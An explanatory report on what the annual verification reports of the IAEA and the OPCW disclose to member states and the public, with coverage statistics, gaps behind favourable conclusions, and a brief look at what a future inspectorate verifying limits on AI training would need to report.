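# Annual verification reports of the IAEA and the OPCW, and what an AI inspectorate would need to report

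## What are annual verification reports, and what are they for?

In an annual verification report, an international inspectorate tells its member states what it checked that year and what it concluded. Two inspectorates have written such reports for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Each has a permanent staff, the Secretariat, which sends out the inspectors and writes the report.

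Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW publishes its full annual verification report. The IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) goes to member states, and the public gets only its opening parts, a short Safeguards Statement with the year's conclusions and a background section. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) begins with an invitation to the IAEA's governing board to release just those two parts. The OPCW's counterpart, the Verification Implementation Report (VIR), goes to member states under confidentiality rules.

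### What the inspectors check

The IAEA's work rests mainly on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept "safeguards", the IAEA's name for its system of checks. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) includes the model text for these states' agreements with the Agency. The model text's stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to build a nuclear explosive.

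The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. For most of its history, its largest task was watching states destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Most inspections now take place at ordinary chemical plants, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The other 29 concerned chemical weapons directly, including munitions that Japan abandoned in China.

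### From declaration to conclusion

Verification starts with a declaration, a state's own account of its material, sites or activities. Under the nuclear model agreement, a state keeps records of all its nuclear material and sends the IAEA reports based on them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their relevant chemicals and facilities every year. The OPCW Secretariat's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reviews the latest declarations and also covers the production that states anticipated for 2026.

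Inspectors then examine records, measure material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place for monitoring between visits. They must make their own measurements because adding up the state's figures again would not be enough. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

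Evaluation comes next, mostly at headquarters. Analysts compare what the state declared with what the inspectors found, and both with outside information such as open sources and material from third parties. In nuclear accounting, part of this is arithmetic. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If it actually holds 519 kg, the "material unaccounted for" is 1 kg. That gap means little if the measurement error is 2 kg either way, but it needs an explanation if the error is only 0.2 kg. The model agreement therefore requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy with each such figure.

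Other evaluations can go on for years. In 2024 an OPCW team was still trying to establish whether Syria's declarations, which began in 2013, were complete. Each shortcoming in the declarations stays open until the Secretariat has enough information to close it.

The last part is a carefully worded conclusion. For most states, the IAEA writes that it found "no indication" of diversion and concludes on that basis that the material remained in peaceful activities. This is weaker than proof that no material was diverted. How much it should reassure a reader depends on how thoroughly the inspectors looked and where they were allowed to look.

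### What a state has signed

A state's agreements with the IAEA set the limits of any conclusion about it. Four terms recur.

A *comprehensive safeguards agreement* gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. An *additional protocol*, based on a model that the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access to information and places so that they can also look for what the state has not declared. A *small quantities protocol* suspends most of the usual procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. The *broader conclusion* is the finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities and that none was undeclared. The *Safeguards Statement for 2023* explains that the IAEA draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional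 protocol, and only after completing its evaluation.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with these results:

| Agreements in force | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
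| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| Agreements on specified items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offers by the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

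For 92 states, the favourable conclusion covered only declared material. Another 15 states received no conclusion. The original small quantities protocol, standardised in 1974, suspends both the requirement for a state to submit its first inventory report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA's Board revised the text in 2005, and the agency has since stopped drawing conclusions about states that keep the old version. Nobody has accused these 15 states of wrongdoing, but inspectors lack the means to check.

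### Who governs the inspectorates

The IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), divides authority between two bodies of states. Every member has a seat and a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, approves the budget and elects most of the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members and directs the Agency's work. Some of them hold their seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology. Most Board decisions need only a majority of those voting. In November 2025, for instance, 19 votes were enough to pass a resolution urging Iran to let safeguards resume in full (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

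A Director General heads the Secretariat under the Board's authority. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from anyone outside the Agency. When inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

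The OPCW is structured similarly. All parties to the Convention meet in the Conference of the States Parties, which sets the number of industry inspections through the yearly programme and budget. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the Secretariat between sessions and can meet at short notice. It did so on 12 December 2024, four days after the Syrian president fled the country, to discuss the future of the Syrian chemical weapons programme.

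At both the IAEA and the OPCW, the people who write the annual report work for the governments that read it, and it reports on those same governments.

### Judging states and judging inspectors

Readers may want to learn from an annual report whether states kept the agreement and whether the inspectorate did its work well. They can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

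Suppose a treaty covers 200 sites and the inspectorate's standards require it to inspect each one every year. This year the inspectors visit only 100 sites, picked at random, and find nothing wrong. The inspectorate truthfully reports that it found no indication of a violation, just as it would have after 200 clean inspections. But if one site hides a violation, and an inspection there has an 80% chance of uncovering it, then visiting only half the sites cuts the chance of catching it from 80% to 40%. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the inspectors visited all the sites or half of them.

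Readers can also mistake poor compliance for poor inspection. An inspectorate that exposes a serious breach may well have done excellent work that year.

To judge the inspectors, a reader needs performance measures, which show how far the work achieved its purpose. One is goal attainment, the share of facilities at which inspectors completed the checks that their own standards require. In the invented case it is 50%. Output measures, such as the number of inspections or inspector days, are much easier to find but much less useful. The IAEA reported over 3,150 verification activities in the field in 2024, and added that "as a result" it could draw conclusions for 175 states. The count gives readers an idea of the workload, but they can't tell what the inspectors left undone without knowing how many checks the Agency's standards called for.

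Even a proper performance measure needs an explanation beside it, so that readers know why inspectors missed a check before blaming anyone for it. Iran is an example. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. In the same resolution it separately found that the Agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place. Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites followed within days, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the Agency had been unable to meet its obligations at any declared Iranian site except the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Goal attainment in Iran must have fallen sharply, but poor work by the inspectors is unlikely to be the reason.

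Even a perfect score does not show that verification is adequate, since the standards may be too low. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* traces the additional protocol to several shocks of the 1990s, including the discovery that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who complete every required check on declared material can still miss a programme that a state runs elsewhere.

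### Who reads the reports

The governing board uses the reports to decide how to act. Before it reports a state to the Security Council, it needs evidence about that particular state and some idea of how strong the evidence is. The model agreement requires the Board to weigh the "degree of assurance" that the inspectors' measures provided. The Board also supervises the Secretariat, so it needs the performance measures more than any other reader.

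Other member states help pay for the inspections and rely on them for some of their security. They want to know whether their neighbours comply, and whether they can believe the inspectorate when it reports compliance. Governments also use the report to press one another. When the Board discussed the SIR for 2025, the EU noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA had drawn no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities, and it urged states with outdated small quantities protocols to replace them. Australia raised both points and also thanked the Agency for information about the inspectorate itself, on how the safeguards department uses AI.

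An inspected state wants a fair finding and the protection of its industrial secrets. A favourable conclusion is good publicity, and it means the IAEA can reduce the frequency and intensity of its routine checks. The United Arab Emirates announced its fourth broader conclusion in a row in November 2026. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) quotes the country's nuclear regulator, which credited the UAE's "unwavering commitment" to transparency. A state that receives a favourable conclusion has little reason to ask how thorough the inspectors were.

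The public, including journalists, researchers and members of parliament, also needs enough information to judge the states' conduct and the inspectors' work without taking either on trust, and it depends on others for all of that information. Even the Safeguards Statement is published only after the Board agrees. Australia's written statement, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), includes a request for the Board to agree to its publication. National governments sometimes publish some of the information, but as inspected states they are reporting on themselves. For example, British law requires a yearly report to Parliament, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the country's own declarations and inspections under the Convention.

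### Why an AI inspectorate would face the same questions

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet. If states agreed to limit AI development, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model, they would probably need one, and its work would be much like that of the IAEA and the OPCW. Governments or companies would declare their data centres and large training runs. Inspectors would check some of them, analysts would look for signs of undeclared sites, and a secretariat would have to report the overall conclusions to the parties.

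A report of "no violation found" from an AI inspectorate would be as hard to interpret as it is in the nuclear case. It could mean that everyone had kept to the limit, that the inspectors had reached only half the data centres, or that they could not recognise a forbidden training run with the methods they had. The parties would be commercial and military rivals, each with a strong interest in seeing the others' results and hiding its own. A new inspectorate would also have no record of past successes, so its first reports would have to provide the grounds for trusting it.

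## What does the IAEA tell its member states that it does not tell the public?

The public can find out what the IAEA concluded about each state. Member states also learn how often inspectors visited, what the work cost and how often something hindered it. But even the full Safeguards Implementation Report leaves out facts a government might want, such as which states kept inspectors out of parts of their nuclear facilities.

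### One year's cycle

The SIR dates from the late 1970s, when the NPT was bringing many more countries under safeguards and the Board needed a regular account of how the whole system was working.

Each report covers a calendar year. The Secretariat finishes reviewing its evaluations of individual states in the first three months of the following year and circulates the report to member states in the spring. The report for 2019 is dated 29 April 2020 and marked "Restricted Distribution". The Board discusses each report in June.

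On the cover, the Secretariat invites the Board to "take note" of the report and to authorise the release of the Safeguards Statement (Part A) and its background section (Part B). Taking note means acknowledging the report without ruling on whether each conclusion is right. When the IAEA published its Statement for 2019, it said that the Board had received the same conclusions in June as part of the SIR.

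The report for 2025 came before the Board in June 2026 as document GOV/2026/24. On 9 June, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for these two parts to be released.

### What is in the full report

One fairly recent example, the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), is publicly available in full. Arms Control Law posted it online in a blog post, *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020), about a month before the Board discussed it. The report has 95 numbered pages. Parts A and B take up the first 21, and a third of those pages list the agreements that each state has in force.

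| Part | Contents | For release? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Safeguards Statement | The year's conclusions, by type of agreement | Yes |
| B. Background and Summary | How the IAEA reaches its conclusions, the names of the states in each category, and short sections on Iran, North Korea, difficulties and money | Yes |
| C. Implementation | Results for each group of states, with notes on particular cases | No |
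| D. Areas of difficulty | Problems with reporting, access, measurements and cooperation | No |
| E. Effectiveness and efficiency | Equipment, laboratories, data analysis, quality control | No |
| F. Expenditure and resources | Costs by state, donors, staff, training | No |
| G. Further activities | Voluntary reporting, and monitoring of neptunium and americium | No |
| Appendices | Inspections, field days and declarations, for all states together and state by state | No |

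Part E mostly covers tools, and much of it would interest only a specialist. At the end of 2019 the Agency had 1,425 cameras at 261 facilities in 37 states. It bought 1,951 satellite images that year, more than twice as many as in 2018.

Some figures in Part E are more useful for judging how well the system works, because its aim is timely detection. The median uranium sample took 113 days from collection to final evaluation. Environmental samples, the swipes that can pick up traces of undeclared work, took a median of 139 days from collection to evaluation report, even after the Agency had cut the time by 40% over eight years.

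The published Part B gives the total cost of safeguards, €142.9 million from the regular budget and another €20.2 million from voluntary contributions. In Part F, the Agency also estimates the regular-budget cost for each state. Japan was the most expensive at €20.3 million, followed by Iran at €18.2 million and Canada at €11.9 million. These three accounted for 40% of the costs the Agency could assign to a particular state, while many small countries cost €26,000 each. North Korea cost about €1.5 million although no inspector went there, because the Agency pays to stay ready to return.

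Part F also lists donors. The United States gave almost €19 million, or 68%, of the €28 million in voluntary contributions allotted to safeguards in 2019. Member states can therefore see how much of the IAEA's extra work depends on one government.

### How the public conclusions are worded and counted

Each conclusion in the Safeguards Statement follows the "no indication" formula, and its scope depends on a state's agreements and on whether the Agency has finished evaluating it. The Statements for three years give these counts:

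| States | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 69 | 74 | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only, conclusion about declared material | 44 | 45 | 31 |
| Original small quantities protocol, no conclusion | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Agreements on specified items | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 5 | 5 |
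| Total | 183 | 189 | 190 |

The number of states with the broader conclusion grows slowly, and Morocco was the only state added in 2024. The number in the third row changed much more, falling from 45 to 31, but worse behaviour by states did not cause the fall.

In 2019, 32 states still had the original small quantities protocol, and all 32 received a favourable conclusion about their declared material. According to the activity tables at the back of the full report, inspectors did not visit 30 of these states that year. The two they did visit, Kyrgyzstan and Namibia, also had additional protocols.

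The IAEA announced in the Statement for 2023 that it would stop doing this. Fifteen states received no conclusion for 2024, including one that had an additional protocol. The other 14 had none, which explains the drop from 45 to 31.

The new policy may also have affected the states. The IAEA reported that four amended their old protocols in 2024 and two gave theirs up. The average between 2013 and 2019 was about two a year.

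Favourable conclusions fell from 189 to 175 as a result. The Agency had become stricter about what it would assert, but someone who followed only the totals might think compliance had declined.

The wording has also changed, so comparing one year with another requires checking the text as well as the numbers. By 2023 the Secretariat had added a finding that it saw no sign of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, which covers a known plant secretly handling material that is not in its records. In 2019, the Agency could draw the broader conclusion only if it had found nothing that would give rise to a "proliferation concern". In the 2023 version, the phrase is "safeguards concern".

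The second row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because an evaluation can remain under way for very different reasons. In 2019 the 62 states in this row included Iran, where inspectors spent 1,849 days in the field, including travel and rest, and Haiti, which they did not visit. Haiti was also among 23 states in the row that submitted no declarations under their additional protocols that year, so the Agency had little to evaluate. Part B names all 62 states in a single alphabetical list, so only readers with the appendices can tell which states were under intense scrutiny and which had not submitted their declarations.

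The totals also leave out some places. North Korea is not among the 183 states counted for 2019, because the Agency has had no inspectors there since April 2009. Taiwan is not counted either, but a footnote extends the broader conclusion to it, and inspectors spent 241.5 field days there in 2019, more than in Belgium. The totals also exclude states that have joined the NPT but have not brought a comprehensive agreement into force. There were ten at the end of 2019 and three at the end of 2024.

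### Gaps behind a favourable conclusion

The published conclusion uses the same wording whether or not inspections went smoothly that year. Part C contains the exceptions, and three from 2019 change how one should read that conclusion.

Part B lists Ukraine, without comment, among the 69 states with the broader conclusion. A footnote in Part C adds that inspectors did not carry out one planned check at a research reactor that held declared nuclear material in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Agency still drew the broader conclusion because the rest of its information about Ukraine gave it no cause for concern.

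Japan also received the broader conclusion. By the end of 2019, inspectors had re-verified about 83% of the nuclear material that was at the Fukushima Daiichi plant at the time of the 2011 accident. They could not reach the material in the three damaged reactors. Instead, the Agency monitored the site with remote cameras and radiation detectors and sent inspectors at short notice, so that nobody could remove material from the reactors without its knowledge. This is a sensible substitute, but it provides a different kind of evidence from measuring the material, and the published conclusion for Japan is identical to the one for Switzerland.

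Libya lost the broader conclusion that year. The Secretariat mentioned this on the cover without naming the country, and in Part B Libya is one of the 62 names in the long list. In a footnote to Part C, the Secretariat explained that the Agency could not verify what Libya had told it about nuclear material at one location, and that this had "eroded" its ability to apply safeguards there. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, which drew on a copy of the full report, attributed the problem to poor security in the country. Inspectors made no visits to Libya in 2019, although it had two facilities under safeguards. The Agency still concluded that Libya's declared material remained in peaceful activities.

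The conclusions may still have been right, because the Agency weighs everything it knows about a state, and one missed check need not outweigh the rest. But a member state with the full report can decide for itself how much the gap matters, while a public reader does not know there was one.

### The same difficulties, with and without the numbers

Both versions describe what went wrong during the year, in six paragraphs in the public Part B and 21 in the restricted Part D. The public account is largely the restricted one without the figures. Two of its paragraphs match the opening of the restricted account almost word for word, but it leaves out most of the detail that follows.

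| Subject | Part B (public) | Part D (member states) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Some national authorities have issues with "provision of access" | Three states kept inspectors out of areas inside declared facilities. Five more did not provide timely access, equipment or services |
| Visas and approval of inspectors | Not mentioned | Visa problems in about a tenth of states. Limits or long delays in accepting inspectors in about a fifth |
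| Accounting | Issues with the "technical effectiveness" of national systems | Biased or poor measurements, or poor accounting, in 21 accounting areas |
| Declarations and reports | 19 states had yet to send their first inventory reports or first declarations under additional protocols | 23 states sent no declarations under additional protocols in 2019, and 18 sent them very late |
| Answers to questions | Issues with "cooperation and logistical support" | The Agency had to make extra efforts to get answers or support from 21 states |

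The public version leaves out the most detail on access. In the three states that closed off parts of their facilities, the restrictions "precluded" the Agency from verifying that no undeclared nuclear material was there. The national authorities had told the inspectors that the areas contained none, and the inspectors wanted to check for themselves. By the end of the year the Agency had resolved one of the three cases and made significant progress on the others. Part B lists access only as one of several areas in which some national authorities have issues, which could mean anything from a minor delay to a refusal of entry.

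A plant divides its material into accounting areas and keeps separate books for each. In 21 of these areas, the "material unaccounted for" or a related figure was too large, or too consistently in one direction, to be explained by chance. The Agency attributed the problem to the operators' measurements and bookkeeping, and found no sign of diversion. It drew up balances for 85 areas that year, so if all 21 were among them, the problem affected about a quarter.

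Poor measurement is a plausible explanation, and the Agency can check it to some extent against its own samples. But a state diverting small amounts of material would prefer that explanation, and poor measurements make a real loss harder to detect. A government whose neighbor has a large nuclear industry would want to know that there were 21 such areas rather than one or two.

Both versions state, in nearly the same words, that despite these issues the Agency found nothing that in its judgement gave rise to "proliferation concern". Public readers therefore get this reassurance in full, with only an outline of the problems.

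The restricted version mostly does not name the states that caused problems. Governments on the Board learn from Part D that three states restricted access, but not which three. The activity tables don't identify them either, because they give the number of inspections in each state but not the number of times inspectors were turned away.

The public part can be blunt about some countries. Part B for 2019 names all 32 states with outdated small quantities protocols. In the published background for 2023, the IAEA complained that Iran had barred several experienced inspectors, which had "directly and seriously affected" its work at the enrichment plants. Iran's case had been before the Board for years, so there was little confidentiality left to protect. States with smaller or newer problems stay anonymous in both versions.

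### Where the inspectors went

The appendices contain the most information that the public does not get. They list the number of facilities, inspections, field days and declarations for each state.

One can work out from these tables how many states the inspectors visited. In 2019 the IAEA applied safeguards for 183 states. It recorded field days in 80 of them and none in the other 103. Most of the 103 have little or no nuclear material, so there may have been nothing to inspect. But the Philippines, Viet Nam, Jamaica, Latvia and Tajikistan each had at least one facility under safeguards, received no visit and still got the broader conclusion.

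If 2025 was like 2019, inspectors visited fewer than half of the states with safeguards agreements. Published numbers can easily give a different impression. An Agency video that Xinhua reported on said the 2025 field verifications took place "in 191 states", which is roughly the total number of states with such agreements.

The visits are also spread very unevenly across countries. Japan, Iran and Canada together accounted for nearly half of all field days in 2019. Visits under additional protocols fell from 183 in 2018 to 149 in 2019, of which Iran received 33 and Japan 24.

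A favourable record brings fewer inspections. The largest group in the tables is the 67 states, plus Taiwan, where the Agency had drawn the broader conclusion and then adjusted its routine checks. Inspectors visited 385 of the 553 facilities in this group, or 70%, including all five enrichment plants but only 52 of the 105 research reactors. In India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only specified items, they visited 23 of 24 facilities.

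This pattern makes sense if the Agency is right to trust the states in the first group, because it can then put its effort into the plants and countries where diversion would matter most or is harder to rule out. Readers cannot tell from a count of visits whether the inspectors completed all the checks their plans required.

The public Statement refers to material in "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states without giving the share selected, which the appendix shows was fewer than 3%. These states had offered 400 facilities for inspection, and the Agency had selected 11, or parts of them, and inspected ten. In the United States it had selected one of 273. The Agency has a good reason to select so few, since these states are allowed nuclear weapons and it gains little by checking their civilian reactors.

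### The report for 2025

Governments that had read the SIR for 2025 disclosed some of its contents in their speeches to the Board. Australia's statement, for example, shows that the report has a section on nuclear-powered naval vessels, which includes the Agency's talks with Australia about the Australian programme.

Such speeches are an imperfect substitute for the text. Australia, for example, thanked the Agency for the work that had allowed it to draw "the safeguards conclusion" for Ukraine despite the war, but did not specify which conclusion. The difference matters because by 2023 Ukraine had dropped from the broader conclusion to the narrower one about declared material.

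The most serious finding concerned Iran. According to Australia, the Agency could draw no conclusion about material that included Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Journalists had seen a separate confidential report on Iran a few days before the Board met. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* quoted the Agency as unable to give any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

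A gap like this does not fit easily into the yearly count. In the Statements for 2019 and 2023, the Agency placed each state in a single category, apart from some overseas territories. It moved Libya to another category when it could no longer verify part of the country's material. For 2025, the Agency withheld its conclusion for certain material at certain facilities in Iran. The public would learn very little about that from a count of states with a favourable conclusion, whichever way the Agency counted Iran.

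The withheld conclusion means that the inspectors did not know whether Iran had diverted the material, not that they found it had. The Board decides through its own procedure whether a state has broken its obligations, and in September 2026 it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

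## What does the OPCW tell its member states, and what does it publish?

The OPCW publishes more than the IAEA about what its inspectors did, but less about what they concluded. It publishes how many chemical plants they visited in a year and how many visits found issues that needed follow-up. No public OPCW document gives a yearly conclusion for each country, as the IAEA's Safeguards Statement does. The full report, the Verification Implementation Report (VIR), goes only to member states, and no copy seems to have leaked.

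### The layers of reporting

| Document | Who gets it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Verification Implementation Report (VIR) | Member states | The full account of the year's verification |
| Redacted declarations | Member states, twice a year | What other states have declared, with some details removed |
| Briefings to the Executive Council | Delegations | Updates on inspections and on the destruction of weapons |
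| Verification summary | The public, at least until the edition for 2018 | Unclassified statistics and a list of recurring problems |
| Annual report on implementation of the Convention | The public | All the OPCW's work, with one chapter on verification |

The rest of the reporting draws on the declarations, most of which are already classified when they reach the Secretariat. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), member states submitted 810 documents in 2018, totalling 8,926 pages, and had classified 77% of those pages. About 12% of the pages were classified at the highest of the three levels, "OPCW Highly Protected". The Secretariat asked governments to classify as little as possible.

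A government can use the redacted versions to compare a neighbour's declarations with what it knows from trade records or intelligence, while the public gets only worldwide totals.

The Secretariat also briefs the Executive Council on its inspections. In July 2025 it put the slides on a server for delegations (OPCW, *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council*, 2025), and it was still giving such briefings in March 2026, including one on the destruction of weapons (OPCW, 2026). The published records give the subject of each briefing but not its contents.

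### What is known about the VIR

The public cannot read the VIR but can follow its path through the Council. The report for 2018 is dated 15 May 2019. Member states sent comments, which the Secretariat collected in a note on 27 June, and an addendum followed on 1 July. The next day, the Council's chairperson issued a summary of informal consultations about the report. The Council "considered and noted" the report at its July session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2019). A supplement followed in August.

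Member states therefore had about eight weeks to question the report before the Council considered it. The public record does not show whether they asked for corrections, more detail or softer wording.

The next two reports took longer. In July 2020 the Council put off the VIR for 2019 until its October session, according to the OPCW's 2020 edition of the same report. The VIR for 2020 is dated 24 June 2021, and the Council noted it that October, more than nine months after the year it covered had ended.

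The VIR for 2018 has the reference number EC-91/HP/DG.1. "HP" almost certainly stands for "Highly Protected", since the same letters appear on other sensitive papers, such as the assessments of Syria's declaration. The note on states' comments and the chairperson's summary do not have these letters, so the discussion was apparently less secret than the report.

In 2009 member states agreed on guidelines for declaring mixtures that contain low concentrations of certain toxic chemicals, and required the Secretariat to report in the VIR how many states had put them into practice. This is the only item we can be certain the VIR includes. The VIR presumably also contains at least the statistics in the public summary, which covers the same work.

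Outsiders cannot know whether the VIR names the countries or plants where inspectors found problems, how it describes those problems, or whether it measures the inspectors' performance. They also cannot tell whether the Secretariat left anything unfavourable out of the public summary. They can check this for the IAEA's 2019 report, because the full text leaked and can be compared with the public summary.

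The VIR seems to have continued after the edition for 2020. The Secretariat numbers its Highly Protected reports for each Council session. In October 2018 the first was a supplement to the VIR and the second was the assessment of Syria's declaration. In October 2024 the Syrian assessment was again number two, so another Highly Protected report probably came before it, which could have been the VIR for 2023. The Secretariat also uses a yearly survey to gather information for the VIR's one known item, and the OPCW sent out the fifteenth survey in July 2025.

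Neither sign is proof. The Council's July 2025 agenda had no item on the VIR, but that is weak evidence because the Council dealt with the reports for 2019 and 2020 in October.

### The summary for 2018

The verification summary was an unclassified note of about 30 pages from the Director-General. It was meant for both the public and governments, especially those of "States Parties that are not represented in The Hague". Some member states may therefore have relied on much the same text as the public.

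The OPCW carried out 299 inspections in 2018, not counting its work in Syria and Iraq. Of these, 58 concerned chemical weapons and 241 took place at industrial sites. But chemical weapons work, including in Syria, took up 55% of inspector days, partly because inspectors were permanently present at the American plants destroying the last declared stockpile.

The Convention sorts industrial sites by what they make. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, run from warfare agents with hardly any peaceful use (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). The largest category is "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are on none of the lists. Some of these plants have equipment that could be switched to making a forbidden product.

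| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2018 | Share | Inspector days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 27 | 11 | 41% | 216 |
| Schedule 2 | 189 | 42 | 22% | 984 |
| Schedule 3 | 401 | 19 | 5% | 196 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,234 | 169 | 4% | 1,657 |
| Total | 4,851 | 241 | 5% | 3,053 |

The numbers in the first column are probably a year out of date. They match those in the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), and a later table in the 2018 summary lists 4,264 sites in the largest category. The share inspected is 4% with either figure.

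### How often inspectors reach a plant

At the 2018 rate of 169 inspections a year, each of the 4,234 sites in the largest category would be inspected once every 25 years on average. By 2024 the OPCW was inspecting 137 of 4,441 such sites a year, about 3%, or an average of one inspection per site every 32 years.

Inspectors visited 1,895 different sites in this category between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and the end of 2018. Even if all of those sites were still operating, more than half of the 4,264 sites then open to inspection had never been inspected.

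The chance of an inspection also differs from plant to plant. The Secretariat takes account of the risk each Schedule 2 site poses, and it selects Schedule 3 and other sites by weighted random selection. A site that makes chemicals in more than one category, and has already been inspected under one of them, should be selected less often.

The Convention also limits how many of these random inspections one country can receive in a year to three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. As a result, plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries can expect the fewest visits. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year, enough to visit each site every 12 or 13 years, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, enough to visit each site every 50 years.

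The regional figures fit this pattern. In 2018 Asia had 58% of all industrial sites open to inspection but received 42% of the inspections, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 5% of the sites and received 11%. Some of this is chance, since Latin America and the Caribbean received only 5% of the inspections in 2017, but Asia's share of inspections was well below its share of sites in both years.

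A random sample of 169 plants, or 4% a year, is quite informative about whether declarations are generally accurate, but it is a weak way to catch one particular violator. If every plant had the same 4% chance of inspection each year, a plant that made something forbidden for five years would have an 18% chance of being inspected at least once in that time, and the inspectors would still have to notice the violation.

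The Convention has a stronger tool for that purpose, the challenge inspection, which a member state can request at a site it suspects. No state requested one in 2018 or 2024.

### What the inspectors found

In 2018 inspectors recorded an "issue requiring further attention" in 13 of the 241 industry inspections. Nine of the 13 were at Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors recorded one in more than a fifth of inspections. In the largest category, they recorded one in three of 169 inspections.

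The summary leaves out what the issues were and where they arose. A missing record and an unexplained chemical could each count as one issue. The number of industry inspections with issues fell from 23 in 2017 to 13, which could mean that plants became more careful, that inspectors became less strict, or that the random selection picked better-run plants.

Minor problems were much more common. In 2018, inspectors noted that they needed further information at 180 inspections, or three out of four, usually because of a flaw in the declaration. Five inspections took place at plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection.

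The public figures also show a large problem with the trade data. When one country exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both declare the amount, and the two figures should roughly agree. For 2017, they differed by more than the permitted margin in 546 of 829 larger transfers, about two-thirds. The Secretariat attributed this to causes such as shipments at the end of the year and differences in national rules. But as long as most of the records disagree for innocent reasons, a real diversion would be hard to spot.

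The summary does not name the countries here either. The Secretariat gives each mismatch a code number, even in its letters to governments, so that officials can discuss it without mentioning classified information.

### What remains in the annual report

The summary for 2018 may have been one of the last. A summary for 2021 should have appeared in about September 2022, but the OPCW's list of Secretariat notes for that year does not include one. The list skips some numbers, two of them from around the time when the summary used to appear, so one could still have been issued. The OPCW does not seem to have announced an end to the series. If the series did end, it probably ended between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic had also cut industry inspections to about 80 a year.

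The annual report is therefore the main public source. The Secretariat drafts it, the Council considers the draft in July, and the Conference of the States Parties approves it in November. The report for 2024 is dated 27 November 2025, almost eleven months after the year ended. The summary, the Director-General's own note, appeared about two months earlier in the year.

The annual report keeps most of the totals but has less of the detail that would help a reader interpret them:

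| Detail | Summary for 2018 | Verification chapter for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and inspector days by type of site | Yes | Yes |
| Number of sites open to inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Industry inspections with issues | 13, by type of site | 11, total only |
| Inspections that showed a need for more information | 180 of 241 | 108 of 200 |
| Larger transfers with mismatched figures | 546 of 829 | 567 of 807 |
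| Industry inspections by region | Yes | No |
| Different sites inspected since 1997 | Yes | No |
| States that had not agreed to back-to-back inspections | Five, by name | No |
| State that had never sent its first declaration | Tonga | One state, unnamed |

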